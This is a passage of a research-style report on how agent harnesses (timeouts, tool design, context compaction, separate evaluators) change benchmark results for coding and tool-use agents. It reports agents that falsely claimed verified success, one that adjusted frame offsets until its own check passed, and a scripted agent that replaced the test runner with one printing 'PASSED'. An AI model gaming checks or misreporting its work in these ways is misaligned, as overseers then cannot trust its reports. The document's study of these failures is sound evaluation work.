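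Rate limits are best handled by ordinary code, which can read the waiting time from the refusal, pause, and repeat the call without involving the model. If the harness instead passes every refusal to the model, each retry uses another round and adds text to the context. The connection to the model can fail in a similar way. In 25 of the 62 runs of Kimi K3 in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, errors in the provider's stream cut off the model's turn. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures but attribute them to the harness's lack of resilience rather than to the model.

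### One hanging command in two harnesses

Li and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a silent timeout. The task, which Kimi K3 attempted in both PI and openJiuwen, was to move a text box in an image to the left. In each run, the model sent a script to GIMP, an image editor that can run from the command line, but left out the command to quit. GIMP finished the script and then waited for input that never came.

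In PI, this was the model's first call to GIMP, after three setup commands. PI's command tool has no default time limit and the model had not set one, so the call never returned and the model received no further text. The run ended at the benchmark's 40-minute deadline with no output file and a score of zero.

In openJiuwen, the first two attempts to use GIMP crashed, and the harness returned the errors. The model moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt hung exactly as it had in PI, but after 300 seconds the harness returned a timeout. The model worked out that the script had no command to quit GIMP, found that GIMP had already written the image, and checked the result pixel by pixel. When it declared the task finished, the harness prompted it to check again, and it ran one more test. The run took 11 minutes and passed.

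The model could diagnose the problem in this case only because the harness gave it the necessary information. Li and colleagues point out that the failure in PI therefore doesn't show that Kimi K3 can't recover from a hang. They also concede that the openJiuwen run was partly lucky, because the hanging call had already produced the file. The model also had two earlier crashes to learn from in that run, so the time limit was not the only difference between the runs.

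A single pair is weak evidence, but the same mechanism explains the 34 stuck PI runs mentioned earlier. It also affects models unequally, and a harness with few safeguards can suit a model that adds its own. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, and it got its best Terminal-Bench 4 score there.

Li and colleagues also coded 192 failure signals, and the response to each, in ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4 that compared OpenHands with PI. The model initiated 180 of the responses without prompting from the harness. Its most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a targeted fix, which resolved 116 of 133 cases, or 87%. That is close to the 90% repair rate assumed in the earlier 20-step calculation, but it applies only to failures that produced a signal, and not to a command that hangs forever, for which the repair rate is zero.

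Time limits can cause a tool call to fail when it is slow but still making progress. Building a large program can take longer than 300 seconds, and a harness with that limit would kill the build before it finished. A better design returns any output produced so far and gives the model the option to keep waiting.

### An edit without its text

OpenHands has a safeguard against the opposite problem, an agent that keeps acting without making progress. Its stuck detector is the rule described earlier that cut off 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi K3's incomplete file edits. On a task to repair a payments pipeline, the model had completed its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen.

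Tool design may explain the difference. Kimi K3 avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has one tool for writing files and another for editing them. When one tool handles several operations, the arguments it requires usually depend on the operation. That is harder to express in a tool definition, and a model is more likely to get it wrong. Splitting the tool removes the ambiguity but adds another definition to the prompt.

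The detector is there for a good reason, because a model that has sent the same broken call four times may well keep sending it. Li and colleagues propose that the harness return the argument error in a structured form and warn the model before ending the run. They also suggest training models on examples of a malformed call followed by its correction, but they tested neither proposal. The trajectories show that most of these runs failed because of malformed tool calls, so a benchmark score from OpenHands alone would have understated how well Kimi K3 can program.

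### The same agent at 19% and at 71%

The largest effect of this kind comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which connected general-purpose harnesses to 350 software repairs in eight groups of programming languages. Each harness is joined to the benchmark by an adapter, code that passes the task in and collects the result. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose harness, with two adapters and the same model, GLM 5.1.

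The bare adapter placed OpenClaw in the test environment and sent it the task, and the model had to write its repair as a patch. A patch is a text file that lists the changed lines with their line numbers and some surrounding code. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make it unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly through its tools, and the benchmark's program generated the patch by comparing the files before and after.

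| | Bare adapter | Full adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 350 | 67.7 | 249.3 |
| pass@1 | 19.3% | 71.2% |
| Patches that could not be applied | 69.1% | Under 1.5% |

The figures are averages over three runs. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, which come from an earlier version of the paper that tested five harnesses instead of seven. With the bare adapter, at most 108 of the 350 patches could be applied, and 67.7 of those, or about 63%, solved the task. If every patch had been usable and had succeeded at that rate, the score would have been 63% instead of 19%, so as a rough estimate the format accounts for about 43 of the 52 points between the adapters. This assumes that the unusable patches were for tasks of ordinary difficulty, but they may have been for harder ones.

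The model's knowledge of programming was the same in both columns, but the full adapter took over a clerical task that ordinary code does reliably and language models do badly. Likewise, the invoice agent should pass a status and a note to `update_record` and let a program handle the accounting system's file format.

A score near 19% could also lead an evaluator to reject a capable system. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures delivery separately from success. Its valid completion rate is the share of runs that end normally and produce output the evaluator can read, whether or not that output is correct. Across 52,168 runs, the harness that gave a model its highest valid completion rate was sometimes different from the one that gave it its highest task score. Some runs ended normally without solving the task, and others earned credit despite ending abnormally.

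### When the environment doesn't match

Tools also depend on the machine they run on. Liu and Han cut off the network during their tests to stop agents from downloading the published solutions. OpenCode's search tools then stopped working, because they download a program the first time an agent uses them. The researchers had to install that program in advance. A company could run into the same trouble when it moves an agent from a developer's laptop to a locked-down server.

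The verifier can break in the same way. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and found many whose outcome depended on the test setup. They repaired 228 tasks mainly for defects in the verifier or environment, and discarded another 19. Most of the repairs corrected the files that run and read the tests. Some of the causes were mundane:

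- A test runner chose its number of parallel workers automatically, started up to 128 of them on small test files, and crashed with the message "no tests ran".
- One machine image lacked a security library, so a test was skipped, and the verifier scored the skip as a failure.
- Some agents set their changes aside with a version-control command and then restored them. This left old compiled files with the same size and timestamp as before, so Python ran the original code instead of the repair.

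In each case, an agent that did everything right would have failed, and its trajectory might not have shown why. Mismatches can also help an agent. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their environments still contained the later commits with the official fixes. After they removed those commits, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 percentage points on the affected set.

### The cost of many tools

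MCP makes it easy to give an agent hundreds of tools. Each tool normally adds a definition to the text that the model processes again at every step. Liu and Han measured the fixed text, made up of the system prompt and tool definitions, that three coding harnesses send with each step. It came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode, against 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single command-line tool. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps per task on a set of hard software repairs, so the fixed text alone came to about 1.7 million tokens per task.

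Caching lowers the cost of sending tool definitions, since DeepSeek charges about 3% of the full price for input it has already processed, but the definitions still occupy part of the context window. An agent with few tools can still use many tokens. mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on the same tasks, its history grew with each step, and it used the most tokens of the three.

A long list of tools can also confuse the model. Toolathlon provides 70 tools per task on average and as many as 128, because the harness loads every tool from each application that a task needs. Many have similar names and overlapping purposes. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* describes how this can cause a weaker model to fail.

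In a budget-approval task from the 2026 paper, the standard harness offered a broad set of MCP tools and left the planning to the model. A frontier model managed, but a small one could not reliably work out the procedure or call the right tools. An automated optimiser then revised the harness over 23 rounds, adding instructions, filters and checks during the run. With the revised harness, the small model matched the frontier model's performance at 8% of the cost. Because the changes were combined, the result doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter tool list.

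Strong models seem less sensitive to losing a tool, at least in programming. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on 45 hard repairs. Coding tools can often replace each other; for example, a model can edit a file from the command line. The invoice agent has no substitute for `update_record`, so it couldn't finish the job without that tool.

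Tool search keeps most definitions out of the prompt until the model needs them. Suppose a company has 200 tools whose definitions average 250 tokens. Loading them all takes 50,000 tokens in every round. With tool search, the model starts with one tool that searches the catalogue. It might search for a way to find a purchase order by number, and the harness would return the three closest definitions, about 750 tokens. The search adds a round, and it can miss the right tool if the tool's owner described it in unexpected words. The harness should also append the new definitions to the end of the conversation so that caching still works.

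Calling tools from code reduces the context taken up by tool results as well as by tool definitions. The model writes a short program that uses the tools as functions, the harness runs it, and only what the program prints goes into the context. If an agent checks 300 invoices one call at a time, and each invoice and its order take 600 tokens together, the results alone take up 180,000 tokens. A program could compare all 300 and print only the nine that don't match. But the model has to know the format of the results in advance, and one mistake can affect many more invoices. A program that misreads the tax field could mark every invoice as disputed before the model reads any output. Approval rules therefore have to apply to each tool call inside the program, as well as to the program itself.

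So far, these simpler interfaces have shown more benefit in cost than in success rates. Liu and Han cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which capable models with only a command line did as well as they did with a fuller set of tools, and at lower cost. They also cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which restricting coding agents to running code left pass rates level, while the effect on cost depended on the agent and the kind of task. Both studies concern programming, where models have had the most practice, so they are weak evidence about accounting systems.

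### Results on multi-tool benchmarks

Three benchmarks test agents on tools connected through MCP, but their tasks are difficult in different ways. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured the turn counts below with Claude Sonnet 4 for their comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Typical turns | What the agent has to work out | How the benchmark scores a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 108 | 604 tools in 32 applications | 27 | What a brief, vague request means | A script inspects the final state of the applications |
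| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 220 tools on 36 servers | 3 to 6 | Which tools are relevant, among plausible distractors | By the factual claims in the answer |
| MCPMark | 127 | 5 applications | 18 to 19 | How to carry out detailed instructions | A script for each task |

In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results on Toolathlon. It solved 38.6% of tasks in a single attempt, 51.9% at least once in three attempts, and 20.4% in all three. If its chance of success had been 38.6% on every task, the last two figures would have been about 77% and 6%. The failures therefore clustered on particular tasks, as they did in METR's data. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the pattern of errors is now more informative than the scores.

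Very long tool results, such as a whole web page or every row in a database, were one cause of trouble. They appeared in 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though the tasks were often as simple as comparing prices. Calling tools from code addresses this because the program can discard irrelevant data before the model sees it.

The number of turns explained less of the difficulty. Li, Zhao and colleagues split the tasks into three groups by average number of turns, and the longest group was no harder overall than the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher on the longest group than on the middle one. The researchers suspect that models often failed because they stopped before looking at all the available information. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 30.6% at its standard reasoning setting and 29.0% at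 its high one.

Toolathlon also makes tool selection easier than it would be in practice, because its main tests load only the applications that each task needs. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) includes plausible but unneeded tools in every task, because earlier work had identified difficulty finding the right tool as a primary cause of failure.

Scores on MCP-Atlas are much higher than Toolathlon's 38.6%. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.3% in June. Google and Anthropic each used their own harness, so the 0.3-point gap doesn't establish which model is better. Anthropic's own results are comparable with each other, and in them Claude Fable 5 scored 1.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. MCP-Atlas scores are higher than Toolathlon's partly because the models are eight months newer and the tasks are shorter. Another reason is that an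 agent can score well on MCP-Atlas by reporting the right facts, while Toolathlon requires it to leave the applications in the right state.

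## Why do long runs lose information and end with false reports of success?

A long tool result can cause trouble well after the model reads it, because it stays in the context window for the rest of the run. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text successful runs accumulate. Software repairs averaged 8,800 tokens over 19 rounds, web searches 35,300 tokens over 30 rounds, and office jobs with files and other tools 122,800 tokens over nearly 60 rounds. At about 2,100 tokens per round, an office job would fill a one-million-token window in fewer than 500 rounds.

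A model may perform worse before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls details less accurately as the text in its window grows. The article gives two likely reasons. The model relates every token to every other token, so n tokens produce n² pairs, and its training data contains fewer long texts than short ones.

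The mildest remedy is to delete only old tool results. If that doesn't free enough space, the harness compacts the conversation.

### What a summary leaves out

In the usual form of compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. Most harnesses do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full. Anthropic's context-engineering article and its Claude Code documentation describe what information the model has afterwards.

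| Material | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The project's main instruction file | The harness reloads it from disk |
| Rules that apply only to certain folders | Only what the summary repeats |
| Files the agent has used | The harness rereads up to five, but gives only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens |
| Design decisions and unresolved bugs | The model tries to include them in the summary |
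| Redundant tool output | Gone |

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects performance. They ran four models in one harness, OpenCode, on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs, and training small language models. They forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

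Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of one million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers with frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when its earlier reasoning was deleted before the summary, but the same deletion did not hurt Claude Opus 4.6. The samples were small, with two runs per task and only three papers.

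The summaries were much worse at preserving rules. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. About one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. Salle and colleagues also examined recorded sessions with real users and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They cite a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues in which users' constraints survived compaction even less often, about 17% of the time, though that test mostly used open models with smaller context windows.

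Benchmark scores may not reflect this loss because the agent's work is still on disk. A coding agent that forgets what it wrote can reopen the file, but a rule that appeared only in the conversation is gone. Suppose the clerk tells the invoice agent not to write to Harrow Paper before Friday. After a compaction, the accounting system still lists every disputed invoice, but no system contains the clerk's instruction. The agent may still wait until Friday by chance. It would be safer to put such rules in a file the harness reloads and have `send_email` enforce the important ones.

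*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the model also can't check the summary against a conversation it no longer has, and that compaction introduces errors just when the agent has the least budget left to find them. One response is to keep the original, as in the service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which records every event in a log outside the context window so the harness can fetch any part of it later.

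A saved copy of the history helps only if the agent consults it at the right moment. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible explanation is that an agent is unlikely to search for a missing instruction when nothing in its remaining context indicates that it is missing.

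### Progress in files and progress in the conversation

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model then compressed the history to about 10% of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models that wrote summaries. It did best with summaries from Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5%.

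The results for search and software repair moved in opposite directions. The last two columns come from control runs in which the agent received no history and no summary.

| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Repair, with summary | Repair, edited files only | Repair, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
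| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Late in a repair, the edited files contain most of the progress, and an agent with no memory of the earlier work can still finish 71.9% of the tasks. A summary adds the reasons behind the edits and raises the figure to 86.1%. In a search, the evidence exists only in the conversation, so a later interruption can lose more of it.

These losses are probably larger than most users would see. The repair histories were only a few thousand tokens long, so no ordinary harness would have compacted them, and the limit on further actions left agents no room to repeat a lost search. Agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions when a summary omitted something. They were more likely to stop early when it presented a tentative finding as settled, so a bad summary can lead an agent to treat unfinished work as complete.

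### Handing work to the next session

Some harnesses end the session and start a new one, using files to pass on the work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares the problem to engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. The company asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its claude.ai website. Even with compaction, the agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

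In Anthropic's solution, the first session writes a progress file, a list of the features that the finished website needs, and a script that sets up the project. The list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries, each with steps for testing it and initially marked "failing". Every later session does a limited amount of work, leaves the code in working order and updates the notes. It can also read the project's history in Git, a program that records each change to the files.

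The progress file addresses lost information, and the feature list addresses premature claims of success. The invoice agent could do the same for a month-end job of 300 invoices by keeping a table with one row per invoice. The next session would use the table to see where to resume, and any row still marked "unchecked" would mean the job wasn't finished.

Whether a new session works better than compaction depends on the model. In a March 2026 engineering report, Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety". A new session with a structured handover stopped it, but compaction did not. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not show this behavior, so the engineers went back to compaction instead of starting new sessions.

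### Shortening old results instead of summarising them

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a way to free up space in the context window without a summary. Lewis ran a coding harness called Yuj in two configurations with the same model and tasks. The control kept the whole conversation in the context window and stopped when it was full. The other configuration shortened old tool results, checked for repeated work, and guarded against a few predictable problems with commands.

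The harness starts shortening tool results when the prompt reaches half the context window. It leaves the newest four whole and keeps the beginning and end of each older one, up to a limit that halves each time the result's age doubles. A result's age is the number of newer results. In one repair, the harness cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's view and kept the full version in memory. A fixed rule like this can hide a detail the model needs, but unlike a summary, it can't turn a guess into a fact. Changing old results also makes caching less effective.

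The detector searches the record of commands and results for patterns such as the same command failing with the same error, or repeated reading without an edit. In the same repair, it flagged a tool call that the model had repeated without changing any source code in between. The harness then prompted the model to stop repeating itself and change its approach. The detector is ordinary code, so it makes no model calls.

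Lewis tested the two configurations on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, at three window sizes.

| Context window | Solved by the control | Solved with shortening and detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the harness changes added 29 solutions. Giving the control the largest window added 59, so the changes recovered about half of the solutions lost with the small window. This estimate is rough because Lewis ran each task once per configuration and tested the window sizes at different times.

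Much of the gain probably came from runs being able to continue. With the smallest window, the new configuration took 6,517 turns in total and the control took 3,280, because many control runs stopped when the window filled up. Most current harnesses would have compacted the conversation at that point, and Lewis did not compare the rule with compaction. The study also can't separate the effect of shortening from that of the detector. With the same settings, three other open models also solved more tasks in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53.

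Compression matters less for many current agents because their context windows are large. Li and colleagues found that the openJiuwen harness compressed Kimi K3's context in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, and in only one of 120 tasks from TUA-Bench, a test of general work at the command line. In the Terminal-Bench case, the harness reduced the context from 1,450 messages to three, and from about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The short version still contained the location of the output file, the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume.

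Kimi K3 nevertheless failed 45 of the 63 tasks in openJiuwen. Context was compressed at most once across those failed runs, so lost context can't explain most of the failures. Lost context remains a risk for agents with small windows, for much longer runs, and for rules that exist only in the conversation.

### Thirty-five reports of success

Li and colleagues read the trajectories of all 45 failed tasks. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report, and in every report it stated that it had verified each requirement. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same assurance, it would have been true in only 18 of 53 cases, about a third.

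The agents had usually tested their work, but with checks they wrote themselves. During a run, Terminal-Bench hides the acceptance test that decides whether the work counts as done, so an agent has to infer from the instructions what the test might be. If it misreads a requirement, it can build the same mistake into both the work and its own check. The work then passes that check, and the agent accurately reports the result of a test that doesn't measure the right thing.

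In three of the 35 runs, the agent did see a discrepancy but dismissed it as a defect in its own test code, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. In all three, the work failed a test for the issue the agent had dismissed.

### The console chip

The clearest example is a task to design the main chip of an 8-bit game console. The chip is code that runs in a simulator, and its video output must match a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent gets only a test program for the console to run and never sees the picture.

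Kimi K3, working in openJiuwen, wrote its own software model of the console to predict the correct picture, then counted the pixels where the chip's output differed. This was a sensible start, and the agent found and fixed real defects. The number of wrong pixels fell more than 100-fold.

A small mismatch remained, and the agent changed which pictures it compared instead of finding the cause. It kept the chip's output at frame 40 and advanced its own model to frame 60. This comparison showed no mismatch, which the agent took as proof that the output was exact. The grader compared the output with the real reference and found 123 of 61,440 pixels (0.2%) wrong. The task allows no errors, so the score was zero.

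Comparing different frame numbers from two simulations can be valid, since one might take longer to start. But the offset needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result. An agent that adjusts the offset until the results agree no longer has an independent test.

Kimi K3 solved the same task in DeepSeek Harness. It also had to devise its own check there, but it brought the mismatch to zero by removing the remaining defect. One pair of runs can't establish that the harness caused the difference. The model could evidently do the work, and its failure in openJiuwen came from how it decided the work was finished.

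### Why asking again didn't help

openJiuwen's prompt to check every requirement again is a safeguard for this situation. It appeared in 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read. In the console task, the agent spent seven more turns on checks, used the same faulty comparison, and again reported an exact match.

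The prompt called for more effort but gave the model no new evidence. The timeout in the earlier image-editing task did give it new evidence, by showing that the command had not finished. If an agent's own test can't detect an error, repeating the test doesn't help, so the repair rate in the earlier error-recovery arithmetic is zero for that error.

Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving agents checkable criteria where the task permits and training models on pairs of runs like the two console attempts. Benchmark designers have a reason to hide their tests, since an agent that can read them can write code that does nothing but pass them. A company is freer to share its criteria. If the clerk knows that an invoice total must equal the delivered quantity times the agreed price, the company can give the agent that rule from the start.

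### Testing after the last edit

Tests that an agent writes itself are still useful when they measure the right thing and the agent runs them at the right time. Dan and colleagues analysed runs by three open models, each in three harnesses, on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that ran tests after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This is a smaller gain than doubling the success rate. For example, doubling the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1 raises the chance of success from 90% to about 95%.

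A final test makes sense because any later edit can break something that worked before. But the result is only an association, because the comparison controlled for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run, but not for the difficulty of the task. An agent that is struggling may also run out of time before it can do a final test. A harness could require a test after the last edit of each run with little extra work, and an experiment with that rule would show how much of the effect is causal.

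The median failed run in the same study also wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness, so failing agents had typically kept working rather than given up. Li and colleagues found a different pattern on Terminal-Bench 4, where solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 17 of 20 pairings. A long run may therefore mean that an agent is lost, or that it is doing the work a hard task requires.

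### What a separate evaluator can repair

If an agent judges its own work too leniently, another agent can evaluate it instead. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes a harness for building whole applications with three agents: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before the builder wrote any code for a feature, the builder and evaluator agreed on criteria for calling it done, with 27 criteria in one stage. The evaluator then clicked through the running application in a browser and sent the builder a list of faults.

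The engineer who built the harness compared it with a single agent on a request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, though its physics were rough and one level contained a wall too high to jump. It cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, judged by the harness's designer, and the planner had also given the builder a much fuller specification, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed.

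Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports broader results for a commercial version of the idea. The user describes a good result, and a separate grader compares the output with that description. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. In Anthropic's own tests, the grader raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting in a loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. That gain is useful, but it still leaves many failures on hard tasks.

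An evaluator can have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults, judged them minor, and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, found decisions he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, but it still missed bugs in less accessible parts of the program. Anthropic argues for a separate evaluator because making one sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

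The evaluator also needs access to the right evidence. In a later test, the harness built a music production program, and the evaluator found that the record button did not capture any sound. It was less help with the music itself, because Claude can't hear. An evaluator for the console chip would have faced a similar limit. It might have flagged the agent's comparison of frame 40 with frame 60, but without the reference picture it would have had to construct its own. With that picture, a short program could have counted the 123 wrong pixels without a second model.

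For the invoice agent, ordinary code can do most of the checking. After the run, a script can recalculate the difference between the invoice and the order, read the record's status from the accounting system, and confirm that the mail server accepted exactly one message to Harrow Paper. A model or a person is more useful for judging whether the email is clear and polite.

The check should also run where the agent can't alter it. Dan and colleagues showed why with a scripted agent that replaced the test machine's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The original SWE-Bench Pro setup ran its tests on the machine the agent had just used, and it gave the agent full marks. Real agents also built a fake software component outside the submitted patch when they couldn't download the real one. Their repairs passed on the agent's machine but failed when the researchers applied the same patch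 to a clean copy.

The usefulness of a model-based evaluator depends on how capable the builder is. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the builder could do more of the work reliably by itself, and the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for that work. It still caught missing features in the harder parts of an application, so the engineer kept it but ran it once at the end of the build instead of after every stage.

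## How much does the result change when only the harness changes?

Researchers measure how much a harness matters by keeping the model and the tasks fixed, swapping the harness and comparing the scores. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026. Some report that the harness matters more than the model, while others report that swapping it changes scores little more than running the same agent twice. Much of the disagreement comes from which models, tasks and harnesses they compared, and from two different ways of measuring variation.

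### A grid in which the harness dominates

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the strongest case for the harness. They argue that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar ability, scores often vary as much with the harness as with the model, or more. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and split the variance of the scores into three parts:

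Var(B) = Var(model averages) + Var(harness averages) + Var(interaction)

A model average is one model's mean score over all the harnesses, and a harness average is one harness's mean score over all the models. The interaction is the variation in scores that remains after accounting for both averages, because some models suit some harnesses better than others.

They then built three harnesses and ran three models in each, twice, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had wordy tool definitions and no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context, shortened the tool definitions and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, monitored for loops and could return to an earlier checkpoint.

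| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses averaged 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the variance across models (2.37). Switching harnesses also reversed which of two models scored higher in six of the nine possible comparisons (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of harnesses).

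The ratio of 7.8 is less reliable than it looks because Zhang and colleagues picked models that sat close together on a public leaderboard, so the variance across models had to be small. Most of that variance, 2.37 squared points, could also be noise. If two runs of the same agent disagree on 6% to 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found in other experiments, three equally good models would show a variance of about 1 to 2 squared points here by chance. If the models were equally good, chance would also reverse 4.5 of the nine comparisons on average.

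The gains from the harness are too large for that explanation, and all three models improved at every step. But the gains are measured from a deliberately poor baseline. From the improved harness to the full one, the models gained 9, 5 and 1.5 points.

### One model falls while another rises

Li and colleagues compared existing harnesses in 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Their most striking result came from 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.

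| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 solved (57.1%) | 31 solved (49.2%) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 (34.9%) | 33 (52.4%) |
| PI | 19 (30.2%) | 38 (60.3%) |
| openJiuwen | 26 (41.3%) | 34 (54.0%) |
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 (49.2%) | 35 (55.6%) |

Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower with PI than with OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points higher. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much reruns vary, so some of these differences could be chance. The standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each on n tasks, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). This gives 8.5 points for Claude and 8.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's fall is therefore about 3.2 standard errors, while GPT-6 Astra's rise is only about 1.3 and could easily be chance.

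This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, but both harnesses ran the same 63. A paired test, which compares the harnesses task by task, would probably give a smaller standard error. However, Claude's drop is the largest of 38 same-model comparisons on this benchmark. With that many comparisons, chance could produce at least one gap of 3.2 standard errors up to 6% of the time.

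The ranking reverses between the two harnesses, but Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error, so GPT-6 Astra may be as good there. Claude trails in PI by about 3.6 standard errors. The gap between the two models shifted by 38 points, or 3.1 standard errors, from one harness to the other, which is good evidence that the harnesses suit the models differently.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

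The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, is a large public source of such comparisons. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Most of the harnesses were built for one benchmark, but on three benchmarks the researchers also ran a generalist harness that used the same tools and prompts on all three.

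The specialist harness outscored the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gaps were large. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results on that subset in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. On web tasks, which were run in two specialist harnesses, Claude models did better in one and OpenAI's models did better in the other.

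Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of the data, with 18 models, in their 2026 post *Just a Wrapper?* They found that moving from the generalist to a specialist harness could, in the best cases, deliver the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compared the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy in each harness, so the model may change along with the harness. When Kapoor and colleagues held the model fixed, the generalist was cheaper in 20 of their 24 comparisons. The 100-fold saving presumably arises because the generalist needs a more expensive model to reach the same score.

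Gundlach and colleagues also tried to predict scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. This is limited evidence because most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good harness from an easy benchmark. The results also depend on using the generalist as the baseline. The post acknowledges that a baseline without tool calls would have made many of the other harnesses look amazing.

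A model's place on a leaderboard can depend on the harness as well as the model. On GAIA, pairs of models kept the same relative order across two harnesses only about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Harness gains and grading corrections on CORE-Bench

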